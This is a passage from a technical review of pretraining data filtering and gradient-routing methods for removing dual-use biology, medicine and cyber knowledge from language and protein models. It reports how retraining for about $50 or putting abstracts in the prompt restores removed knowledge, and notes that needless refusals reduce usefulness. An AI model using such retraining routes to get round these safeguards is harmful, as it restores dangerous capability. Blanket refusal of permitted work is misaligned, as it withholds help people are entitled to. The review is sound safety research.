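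Meta's Llama 2 models from 2023 give a rough idea of how much training compute the undetected losses could represent. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.3 percent on MMLU, and the 70-billion-parameter model, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 68.9 percent. Ten times the compute therefore added about 24 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a loss of 1.7 points is equivalent to losing about 15 percent of the training compute.

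Chen and colleagues' tests on prose and code have a similar problem. They use perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so a one percent rise in perplexity is a rise of 0.01 nats in loss. On their scale this would lower a score from 1 to 0.99, which would be hard to see on a chart. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, 0.01 nats is equivalent to losing 22 percent of the training tokens for a model as large as O'Brien and colleagues', trained on as much text. "No significant drop" is therefore compatible with a decline in capability that a developer would notice, though it isn't evidence of one.

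An equivalence test gives stronger evidence, because it can show that any drop in capability is smaller than a stated amount. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran one on models that learn to predict hidden parts of protein sequences. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, up to 4.8 percent of the sequences. For models with 650 million parameters, this raised the prediction loss on viral proteins by 0.161 nats. The loss on other proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models' at every size, and the test ruled out a change of more than 0.02 nats. This is the cleanest evidence of a flat tradeoff in biology, but it may not carry over to text, because immunology and virology papers share many ideas, while training on viral proteins may do much less to help a model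 predict other proteins.

### What the design leaves out

Both experiments kept the amount of training equal, so they measure the effect of changing the composition of the text but not the effect of having less of it. The repetition formula suggests that this second effect is small for filters that remove so little text.

O'Brien and colleagues' models were also weak for their size. To save compute, the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model of similar size, scores 72 percent on the same test. A stronger model might depend more on the removed text because it can learn more from difficult papers, or less if it can work out the same facts from other sources.

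The general tests are easy by 2026 standards. Each question needs one short answer, and none requires the model to write a working program, plan an experiment or follow a long argument. PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag contain hardly any science, so their stable scores are weak evidence about scientific ability.

Neither experiment included reinforcement learning for reasoning, which modern developers use heavily, and O'Brien and colleagues also skipped assistant training. Reinforcement learning strengthens the successful attempts a model already makes, so a filter that made rare successes rarer could slow this learning without affecting scores on a test like MMLU. That seems unlikely for mathematics and programming when the filter removes only biology, but it is a real possibility for biological research, and no one has tested it in these models.

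### What the filters gained

The filtering that caused these small or undetected losses also made O'Brien and colleagues' models harder to misuse through further training. The researchers trained the models on WMDP's collection of 24,453 papers on sensitive biology, going through it twice. This took about 10,000 steps (updates to the model's parameters) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing knowledge but still scored noticeably lower on WMDP-Bio than the unfiltered model.

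The main alternative tested was circuit breaking, which is post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Before any further training, it matched or beat filtering on several tests. But a small amount of training on the biology papers brought the knowledge back, and even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid much of the protection. Training on Wikipedia did not change the filtered models' scores. Filtering may protect less well against harmful behaviour that does not depend on precise facts, such as producing toxic text.

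This was a demanding test because the training papers came from the same collection as the WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues also retrained a model on the 80,000 removed annealing documents that their classifier had scored highest. For the same number of tokens, these documents restored less of the WMDP-Bio score than the WMDP papers did.

Filtering gave almost no protection when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of sensitive papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing unless the prompt included the relevant abstract, in which case they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this improvement, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

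This weakness is serious for models that can search the web. It is also some of the best evidence that filtering reduces capability only slightly, because the filtered models could still read and use technical biology they had not been trained on. They kept most of the skill needed to apply those facts, at least for questions whose answer was in a short passage.

### The price of undoing the filter

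Further training on this scale is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take as the total for four training runs. On that reading, a single run that updates all the parameters needs close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. This estimate looks about right, since at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured in pretraining, 305 million tokens would take about nine hours on one H100, an older chip.

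The filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one when this run ended, although Maiwald and colleagues treat it as enough to recover the lost performance. The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried cost 50 dollars, so a complete reversal would cost more. Even a run ten times as long would cost about 500 dollars, so the difference hardly matters for anyone with a modest budget. In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues completely restored the largest protein model's performance by retraining it on the missing sequences, which cost 47 to 79 dollars.

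The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining it to be the harder part, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. Much of that money presumably went on writing the questions, which an attacker would not need. Still, truly dangerous material may be harder to collect than the published papers in WMDP. An attacker without machine-learning skills would also need help with the training.

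Resistance can be much lower by other measures. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training text for models with up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the loss of an unfiltered one. Those models were smaller, and loss on medical text can improve as soon as a model picks up the vocabulary and style, well before it knows enough to answer expert questions.

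The filtered models' scores in O'Brien and colleagues' study rose with further training. They rose more slowly than with any other safeguard the researchers tested, but the compute needed was still less than a thousandth of what it took to train the model. Casper, one of the two lead authors, overstated the results in a University of Oxford press release, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

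## Scaling experiments: model size, filter strictness and cost

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models of only one size, so their results cannot show whether filtering reduces capability more or less as models grow. Other researchers have trained series of models, from 8 million to 5 billion parameters. In each series, filtering removed more of the target knowledge from larger models and left performance on unrelated material almost unchanged, though the results for adjacent subjects are less reassuring.

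### Removing medicine by the page and by the word

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter. The filters were meant to remove medicine, defined broadly to include diagnosis, treatment, virology, immunology, neurology and human physiology. Epidemiology, psychiatry and non-medical genetics stayed in the training text.

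One filter dropped whole documents, and two, loss masking and removal, worked on single tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but a model may learn something about medical words by reading them.

To label the tokens, they started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They found 600 features that responded to medical content in an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that responded more weakly, so that it covered phrases as well as keywords. Finally, they trained a much smaller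 classifier to copy these labels and used it to label the whole corpus.

The document classifier flagged 18 percent of pages, but 77 percent contained at least one medical token. About seven in ten of the pages that a document filter keeps therefore still contain medical tokens.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

On medical text, the largest model trained with token removal did no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Rathi and Radford calculated these figures much as Shilov and colleagues calculated the compute-equivalent cost. They joined the unfiltered models' results with straight lines on logarithmic axes instead of fitting a curve, and divided the compute that the filtered model really used, $C_0$, by the compute at which an unfiltered model has the same loss, $C_f$:

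$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_0}{C_f}$$

A 30-fold slowdown is equivalent to losing 97 percent of the training compute, and a 7,000-fold slowdown is equivalent to losing 99.99 percent. Filtering is meant to cause a large slowdown on the forget domain.

The amount of text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size, and the figures can be converted to model sizes. On medical text, token removal reduced a model of 1.8 billion parameters to the level of one with about 22 million, and document filtering reduced it to the level of one with about 330 million.

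The 7,000 figure is approximate. The largest model in the series used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so Rathi and Radford probably had to extrapolate well past the last measured point. Measuring by loss also favours token filters, since a model gives almost no probability to a word it never trained on.

For this reason they also gave the largest models some extra training in answering questions, then tested them. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On common health questions, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' answers correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one token-filtered model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

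### The cost in biology and elsewhere

Token filtering slightly lowered the largest models' scores on the biology questions in MMLU. It had no visible effect on the other sciences or on subjects outside science. Answers to general requests got very slightly worse, but this result comes from a single training run. MMLU's biology score is also too noisy to measure such a small loss precisely.

*DETER* follows Rathi and Radford's design with separately trained models and uses a finer measure. For questions, this measure is the model's loss on the text of the correct answer. The table shows the change from an unfiltered model of the same size, so positive numbers mean worse predictions.

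| Parameters | What the filter removed | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Documents, 20% of tokens | −0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 113 million | Single tokens, 15% | +0.02 | +0.80 | +2.39 |
| 224 million | Documents, 20% of tokens | −0.02 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 224 million | Single tokens, 15% | +0.03 | +0.61 | +2.47 |
| 521 million | Documents, 20% of tokens | −0.02 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
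| 521 million | Single tokens, 15% | +0.03 | +0.72 | +2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | Documents, 20% of tokens | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| 1.03 billion | Single tokens, 20% | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |

The damage to biology was between a quarter and a third of the damage to medicine in every row. It didn't shrink as the models grew, at least over this ninefold range of sizes. Some of it is a direct effect of the filter, because MMLU counts questions about human physiology as biology while the filter counts them as medicine. Even so, the results suggest that a filter this broad also harms neighbouring subjects.

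Performance on general text suffered much less, and most of the decline may come from having fewer tokens to learn from. The document filters left the amount of training unchanged, so other pages replaced the medical ones and general loss fell slightly. With token filtering, the placeholders take up room in training but give the model nothing to learn. For the 521-million-parameter model, the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla law predicts that losing 15 percent of the tokens adds 0.028 nats, and the measured increase was 0.03. The predictions for the other sizes are off by about a factor of two.

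At 1.03 billion parameters, the measured increase in loss was twice the prediction. By the same scaling law, an increase of 0.06 nats is equivalent to losing more than a third of the training compute. Part of the measured increase probably comes from medical words that are scattered through the general pages and that the model had never learned to predict.

### Stricter filters

Rathi and Radford traced the frontier for language models most directly, by varying the filter's threshold. They removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, trained a 521-million-parameter model on what was left each time, and compared its loss on medical papers with its loss on biology papers. For the same increase in loss on medicine, token filters raised loss on biology less than document filters did.

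Rathi and Radford then trained models of several sizes at different thresholds, using loss masking. The strictest filters lowered performance across the board, but with enough scale they also came closest to the ideal of high loss on medicine and low loss on everything else. Their explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text but only most of the rest, and a large model can learn ordinary subjects from what remains.

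The frontier should start to bend once no medical tokens are left to remove. If half the tokens in the flagged 18 percent of pages are medical, they make up about 9 percent of the corpus. Scattered passages on other pages add more, so a total of 10 to 20 percent seems likely. A good filter that removes less than this takes out mostly medical text, and the frontier outside biology is nearly flat. A filter that removes 50 percent of the corpus must remove more non-medical text than medical text.

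The refitted Chinchilla law gives the part of the drop in capability that comes only from having less text, assuming the developer neither repeats text nor replaces what the filter removed.

| Share of tokens removed | Added loss, 521 million parameters, 10.4 billion tokens (nats) | Added loss, 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.004 |
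| 20% | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.130 | 0.031 |

This part of the curve steepens gradually. It is about a quarter as high for the larger model, which starts with far more text. The sweep therefore probably overestimates how much general ability a model trained on trillions of tokens would lose from strict filtering. It is weaker evidence about biology, where the loss depends on which text the filter removes.

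### Errors in the labels

Even the best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random and trained new models. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had a smaller effect.

The paper's remedy for a poor classifier is to lower its threshold until it catches nearly everything, then train a larger model to make up for the lost text. This works, but poor labelling then reduces capability, because the lower threshold moves the developer towards the range where stricter filtering also removes wanted capability. Better classifiers avoid some of this loss. When each classifier had to remove exactly 20 percent of tokens, the more accurate ones separated medicine from the rest more cleanly.

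Filtering only the later part of the training text is also a poor way to save effort. Models that trained on unfiltered text for the first 40 percent of the run showed about a tenth of the medical slowdown seen in models trained on filtered text throughout.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer may still want a filtered model to recognise dangerous questions and decline them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training chat versions of their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The document-filtered model refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

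The likely reason is that a model can easily distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. That is enough for a blanket refusal, but not for finer rules. Simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of token-filtered models had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would find it harder to make the model discuss one and refuse the other. Needless refusals also make an assistant less useful, which tests of knowledge would not show.

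### Removing viruses from protein models

In a second scaling study, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. Some developers of released biology models already exclude viral data as a safeguard.

The table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins, which made up 0.9 percent of the sequences. The last column covers a more practical task, ranking mutations by their effect, and gives the change in the correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory measurements.

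| Parameters | Added loss on viral proteins (nats) | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

Only the last two changes in correlation are statistically significant. The gap widens because unfiltered models improve faster with size. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For non-viral mutations, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Filtering barely changed the loss on non-viral proteins at any size.

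Maiwald and colleagues also varied the strictness of the filter. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11 percent of the sequences, and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 percent. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, almost two thirds of the 0.161 nats added by the widest. The loss on other proteins barely changed at any strictness, and even with the widest filter it stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's.

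Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 77.5 percent of the total increase in viral loss in the largest model. For mutations in retroviruses, the correlation fell by an average of 0.342 over six sets of measurements. For the influenza family, it fell by only 0.018 over nine sets. Although the filter barely reduced capability, it gave almost no protection against someone working on influenza.

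The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance had the most room to fall there. Filtering might likewise cause a larger drop on influenza in a stronger model that could otherwise handle it well.

Longer training also made the filtering more selective. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter's effect on viral proteins grew from 0.058 nats after a sixth of the training to 0.147 at the end, while its effect on other proteins fell from 0.005 to 0.002. This is encouraging for language models, since developers now train many of them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

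### The cost of undoing the filter as models grow

The two studies seem to disagree about how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the further training needed, as a share of pretraining, fell with model size, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose. Maiwald and colleagues note the conflict.

When further training is measured as a share of pretraining text, the result depends heavily on how much pretraining text each model had. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 30 times as much as their smallest, so the same amount of further training is a much smaller share of it. The document-filtered models in *DETER* needed 130,000 tokens of medical papers at 113 million parameters and 100,000 at 1.03 billion, while their pretraining text grew ninefold, so the share fell mostly because the pretraining text grew. Maiwald and colleagues gave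 every model the same amount of pretraining text, so the share can rise only if the number of further training tokens does.

That number rose at first. For the widest filter, recovery took at most 0.44 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters and 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, a larger increase than model size explains. At 3 billion parameters, it took 14 to 24. The 3-billion model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million one, so the same number of tokens would have taken 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is within the measured range. The disagreement may therefore be confined to small protein models, where the filter had removed so little that there was hardly anything to restore.

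If the number of tokens stays roughly constant, the price of recovery grows in proportion to model size. A model a hundred times larger than Maiwald and colleagues' largest, which cost under 80 dollars to restore, would cost under 8,000 dollars, which is tiny compared with the cost of training it. As a side effect, recovery at 650 million parameters raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than the filter had.

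In Rathi and Radford's largest models, filtering was harder to undo than a standard method of removing knowledge after training. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing that method, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

### Language models with up to 5 billion parameters

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) reports the largest scaling series so far. The paper mainly studies removable modules, but it also includes ordinary filtered models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The filter removed code in the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised software, and papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics. It kept virology, along with general web pages, other scientific papers and other code.

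As the models grew, performance held steady on the general text and on virology but fell further behind on the removed subjects. In a related experiment, filtered models with 800 million parameters predicted general text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 99 percent as much compute.

Roland and colleagues suggest why the gap widens. A small model gets better at predicting a nuclear physics paper mostly by learning ordinary English and the usual structure of a scientific article, and it can learn both from other text. A large model has already learned these things, so more of its further improvement depends on learning the physics.

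This explanation implies that the capability loss in adjacent subjects could also grow with scale. A larger model's further improvement in immunology, for example, depends more on text about immunology and the fields around it, including any fields the filter removed. The biology figures in *DETER* show no such growth up to a billion parameters. Roland and colleagues report results on general text as one average, so damage to a subject such as ordinary network engineering would be hard to see.

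Their filter also had unusually good labels, because the texts came from sources already sorted by subject. When they left half the training data unlabelled, the filter let all of that half through and so missed half the target text. Filtering then had little effect, and the filtered models predicted the targeted subjects as well as an unfiltered model trained with 85 percent as much compute.

### Extrapolating to frontier models

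Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, using more than 10,000 times the compute that Roland and colleagues used for their largest model. Any claim about frontier models therefore requires a long extrapolation.

There are decent reasons to expect the loss of general capability from filtering to stay small. The loss showed no upward trend across a hundredfold range of language model sizes and a nearly 400-fold range of protein model sizes. The harm from having less data shrinks as the corpus grows, and larger models need fewer examples to learn a subject. However, the argument about data volume fails for a developer who has run out of good text. Mohri and colleagues found that in this situation, given enough compute, quality filters do more harm than good.

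The ability to learn from few examples also makes filtering less safe. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may follow U-shaped scaling, becoming more effective up to some model size and then less effective, because very capable models learn dangerous skills from the few samples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also leaves open whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

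Filters can miss large amounts of text. If 0.1 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus is about the target subject, a filter with 98 percent recall leaves in 300 million tokens of target text, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to retrain their filtered models. A model would probably learn less from those tokens spread thinly through pretraining than if they were concentrated, but a very large model might still learn from them.

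The existing series show no sign of a U-shape. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the amount of medical text that the filter missed must have grown about 30-fold from the smallest model to the largest, yet filtering still became more effective. But if there is a turning point beyond 5 billion parameters, developers would need stricter filters, which would reduce capability in adjacent subjects more. The small losses measured at today's experimental sizes would then come from filters that are too weak for models past that point.

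Labelling may also get harder. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer training the world's most capable model has no better model to provide labels, though sorting text by subject is presumably much easier than mastering the subject.

A capable model might also infer missing knowledge from the data it was trained on. The protein models are a small example. Maiwald and colleagues further trained a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral mutations only. Its correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model before that model had any such training. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead by 0.091.

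No scaling series has tested filtering in language models that reason at length before answering. The existing series measured loss, short answers and multiple-choice questions, but a model that cannot recall a fact directly may still be able to derive it through a long chain of reasoning. A search tool could also put the fact in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use missing information once it was there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. If so, developers who want effective protection in frontier models may have to remove a whole field, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, and accept some loss of capability in closely related fields.

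## Training experiments that isolate knowledge instead of deleting it

When a filter removes a document, the model loses everything it could have learned from it, and when a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole network learns from it. Some researchers have instead kept dual-use text in the training data and controlled which part of the network learns from it. If the dangerous knowledge ends up in one designated part, the developer can delete that part after training and release the rest.

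These methods modify gradients. After each prediction, the training software computes each parameter's gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. Ordinary training then changes every parameter slightly. If the software sets some gradients to zero, the corresponding parameters don't change, even though they were used in the prediction.

### Gradient routing

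Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced this form of the idea in *Gradient Routing*. They add neurons to some layers of a language model, train it from scratch while steering what it learns from chosen tokens into the new neurons, and then delete those neurons. A little more training on harmless text repairs the damage from the deletion.

The researchers first tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. The forget domain was any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the text. When the researchers labelled all of these stories, the knowledge was hardest to restore by retraining if they had used filtering. When they labelled only some, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount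 of text they routed.

Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Once the marked neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help to predict unlabelled stories about forests. The prediction error on those stories is then already small, so training does little to teach the rest of the network the same thing. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely tied to that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

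Their largest model had 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on sensitive biology papers by 1.69 nats, but raised it on ordinary web text by 1.94. After 32 steps of repair on web text and a brief attempt to retrain the model on biology, the loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level on the biology papers and 0.03 above on web text.

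Even a 0.03-nat increase in loss is noticeable. If the model had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the increase would be equivalent to training on about a fifth fewer tokens, according to the refitted Chinchilla law. A longer repair might have reduced the increase.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues moved the masking to a later step. Gradient routing blocks signals as they travel backwards through the network, which also disturbs the gradients of parameters that are supposed to learn. Their method, selective gradient masking, computes every gradient normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero.

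Before training, the developer marks a small part of each layer as removable. In the Wikipedia experiment, the removable part was 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. The training rule then depends on the text's label.

| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the forget domain | Whole network | Only the removable part |
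| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |
| Labelled as the retain domain | Everything except the removable part | Everything except the removable part |

The developer uses text labelled as the retain domain to train the rest of the network to work without the removable parameters. After training, the developer sets all of those parameters to zero.

The model had 254 million parameters and trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology, 3.7 percent of the tokens, could change only the removable part. Of the other text, a tenth counted as labelled and the rest was unlabelled. Biology in an unlabelled medical article could therefore still end up in the removable part through absorption.

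The table gives the compute-equivalent cost for each kind of article, so a negative number is a gain. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
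| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

(The paper also gives the general cost as 6 percent.)

Masking clearly beats the strict filter on the first two rows, removing more biology and keeping much more of the adjacent subjects. The result is mixed against the weak filter. Masking raises the compute penalty on biology from 95 to 99 percent, which turns a 20-fold slowdown into a 100-fold one, but it raises the penalty on the adjacent subjects from 7 to 38 percent. The penalty on general subjects is also larger than it looks, because the filtered models used the freed compute on other articles. The masked model is about 14 percent behind the weakly filtered one on those subjects.

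Shilov and colleagues still argue that masking offers the better tradeoff, because at any given loss on the retain domain their model is worse at biology than a filtered one. For that comparison, they match their model with filtered models partway through training. But a developer willing to give up some medical knowledge for more safety would probably choose a filter between the weak and strict ones rather than stop training early, and the experiment didn't include such a filter.

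The extra forgetting also seems partly shallow. Retraining on biology articles restored the masked model's biology knowledge after 92 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the weakly filtered model and 92 million for the strictly filtered one. When a standard method was used to remove the knowledge after training, retraining restored it after only 13 million. Masking is therefore about as hard to undo as filtering, but the masked model needed only 8 percent more retraining than the weakly filtered one, despite the large gap in their biology loss.

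Masking has a much clearer advantage when labels are missing. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than one percent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Masking again reduced general ability somewhat. With one percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model's loss on English was about the same as that of a filtered model 80 percent of the way through training.

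In principle, one training run gives the developer two models, one with the removable part and one without it. In the standard Wikipedia setting, however, the model was bad at biology even before the deletion, with a compute-equivalent cost of 85 percent. The removable part was probably too small to learn the subject well. A looser setting, with a larger removable part and some shared parameters, reduced the cost before deletion to 30 percent, but the cost on biology after deletion, which should be high, was then only 88 percent.

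### GRAM: one module for each subject

Roland and colleagues designed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, for developers who want both versions of the model to be good. They published it in July 2026. GRAM leaves the ordinary network at full size and adds a module for each dual-use subject, a group of extra neurons in every layer. The output of a layer's neurons is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_0(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

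where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_0$ is the ordinary group of neurons, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is a switch that is either 1 or 0.

On virology text, the ordinary network and the virology module make predictions together. The module learns from every batch of this text, while the ordinary network learns from a random half of the batches. The ordinary network learns from every batch of general text. In a fifth of these general batches, the software also switches on a random module so that general ability won't depend on which modules are on.

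Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. Suppose an unfiltered model trains for 100,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 2.40 nats after 60,000 steps. If a filtered model of the same size finishes training with the same loss on those papers, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the filtered model matches the fully trained unfiltered one. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives something close to the compute-equivalent cost. The result is only roughly comparable with the figures from Shilov and colleagues, who compare finished models of different sizes instead of following a single size through training.

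The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The training data had 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens (0.25 percent of the total) for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. With its virology module on, GRAM had a ratio of about 0.98 on virology. Deleting a module made it do about as badly on that subject as a model that had never trained on it, while general performance stayed close to that of the unfiltered model. Retraining on half a million tokens of the missing subject recovered about as much performance as it did for filtered models.

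Four modules that can each be switched on or off give $2^4 = 16$ configurations from one training run, while filtering would need 16 runs. Roland and colleagues tested six of them: all modules off, each module alone, and all four on. With all four on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone.

A simpler method did nearly as well in most of these tests. It trains an ordinary filtered model, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. The adapters interfered with each other when several were on at once, but filtering and then adding the knowledge back may be enough for a developer who needs only one adapter at a time.

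### Larger models and missing labels

GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at all seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both methods, the ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. At each size, Roland and colleagues tested only the configuration that keeps virology, and they trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters is anomalously high, which they attribute to a change in their training code.

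Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though the ratio falls. For example, a 5-billion-parameter model with a ratio of 0.5 on nuclear physics predicts papers in that field as well as an unfiltered model of the same size halfway through training, and far better than a fully trained model with 50 million parameters. An attacker cares about what the model can do, so developers can't rely on the ratio to keep larger models below a fixed level of danger.

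The most promising result comes from the experiment with 400-million-parameter models that left half the training text unlabelled, where filtering had little effect. GRAM trained every module and the ordinary network together on each unlabelled batch.

| Method | Ratio on the removed subjects | Ratio on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, half the labels | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| GRAM, half the labels | 0.60 | 0.96 |

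GRAM removed far more of the knowledge, and the effect on general text was equivalent to losing about three percent of the training compute. That estimate is uncertain, because a filter with complete labels had a compute ratio of only 0.92 on general text in the same experiment. Roland and colleagues suggest that text about the four subjects also helps with general text. If so, removing one percent of the tokens had the same effect as losing eight percent of the compute, which is hard to reconcile with the average ratio of 0.99 for filtered models with 800 million parameters. Differences of a few hundredths in these ratios are probably too small to rely on.

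### DETER: training against the forget domain

*DETER* trains a model without a removable part. The paper's filter for medical documents removes 20 percent of all tokens, and the model trains on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. The aim is to make medical knowledge harder to restore by further training.

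The loss was 0.01 to 0.04 nats higher than an unfiltered model's on general text and 0.59 to 1.01 nats higher on biology questions. The filter caused part of the increase on biology questions. The next table, calculated from the published figures, shows how much the reversed steps added.

| Parameters | General text (nats) | Biology questions (nats) | Medical questions (nats) | Tokens to undo, filter alone | Tokens to undo, with reversed steps |
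|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +0.05 | +0.52 | +2.55 | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | +0.05 | +0.43 | +2.95 | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | +0.06 | +0.30 | +3.42 | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | +0.03 | +0.15 | +2.82 | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

The tradeoff improves with size, since the damage to biology performance shrinks while the resistance to retraining grows. The largest model isn't quite comparable with the others because its reversed steps were weaker, which may explain part of the drop in the last row. Its added loss on general text is also still substantial. By the refitted Chinchilla law, 0.03 nats is equivalent to training a model of that size on about a fifth fewer tokens.

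This is a 20-fold increase in a tiny number. At the same rate as O'Brien and colleagues' attack, training a model with a billion parameters on 2 million tokens would cost well under a dollar. However, matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers did not fully restore the 521-million-parameter model's abilities, and it still did worse on medical questions than a filtered model retrained to the same loss.

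The reversed steps increase training compute by about 2 percent and memory use by a third to a half. The extra memory holds a second record of past gradients, which the optimizer uses to scale each weight update. When the ordinary and reversed steps shared one record, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 nats in the smallest model, compared with 0.57 with separate records. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. Labelling errors also do more harm than in filtering, because the model trains against any harmless document in the suppression set. Based on the classifier's measured precision, about 6 percent of the documents in that set were harmless.

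### Whether the frontier gets flatter

Routing could let developers reach high levels of safety while losing less harmless data. In the hypothetical corpus of a million documents, raising a filter's recall from 50 to 99 percent removed nearly 119,000 additional harmless documents. If absorption reliably isolated the knowledge in the unlabelled half of the target documents, a developer could label only the obvious targets and keep those harmless documents.

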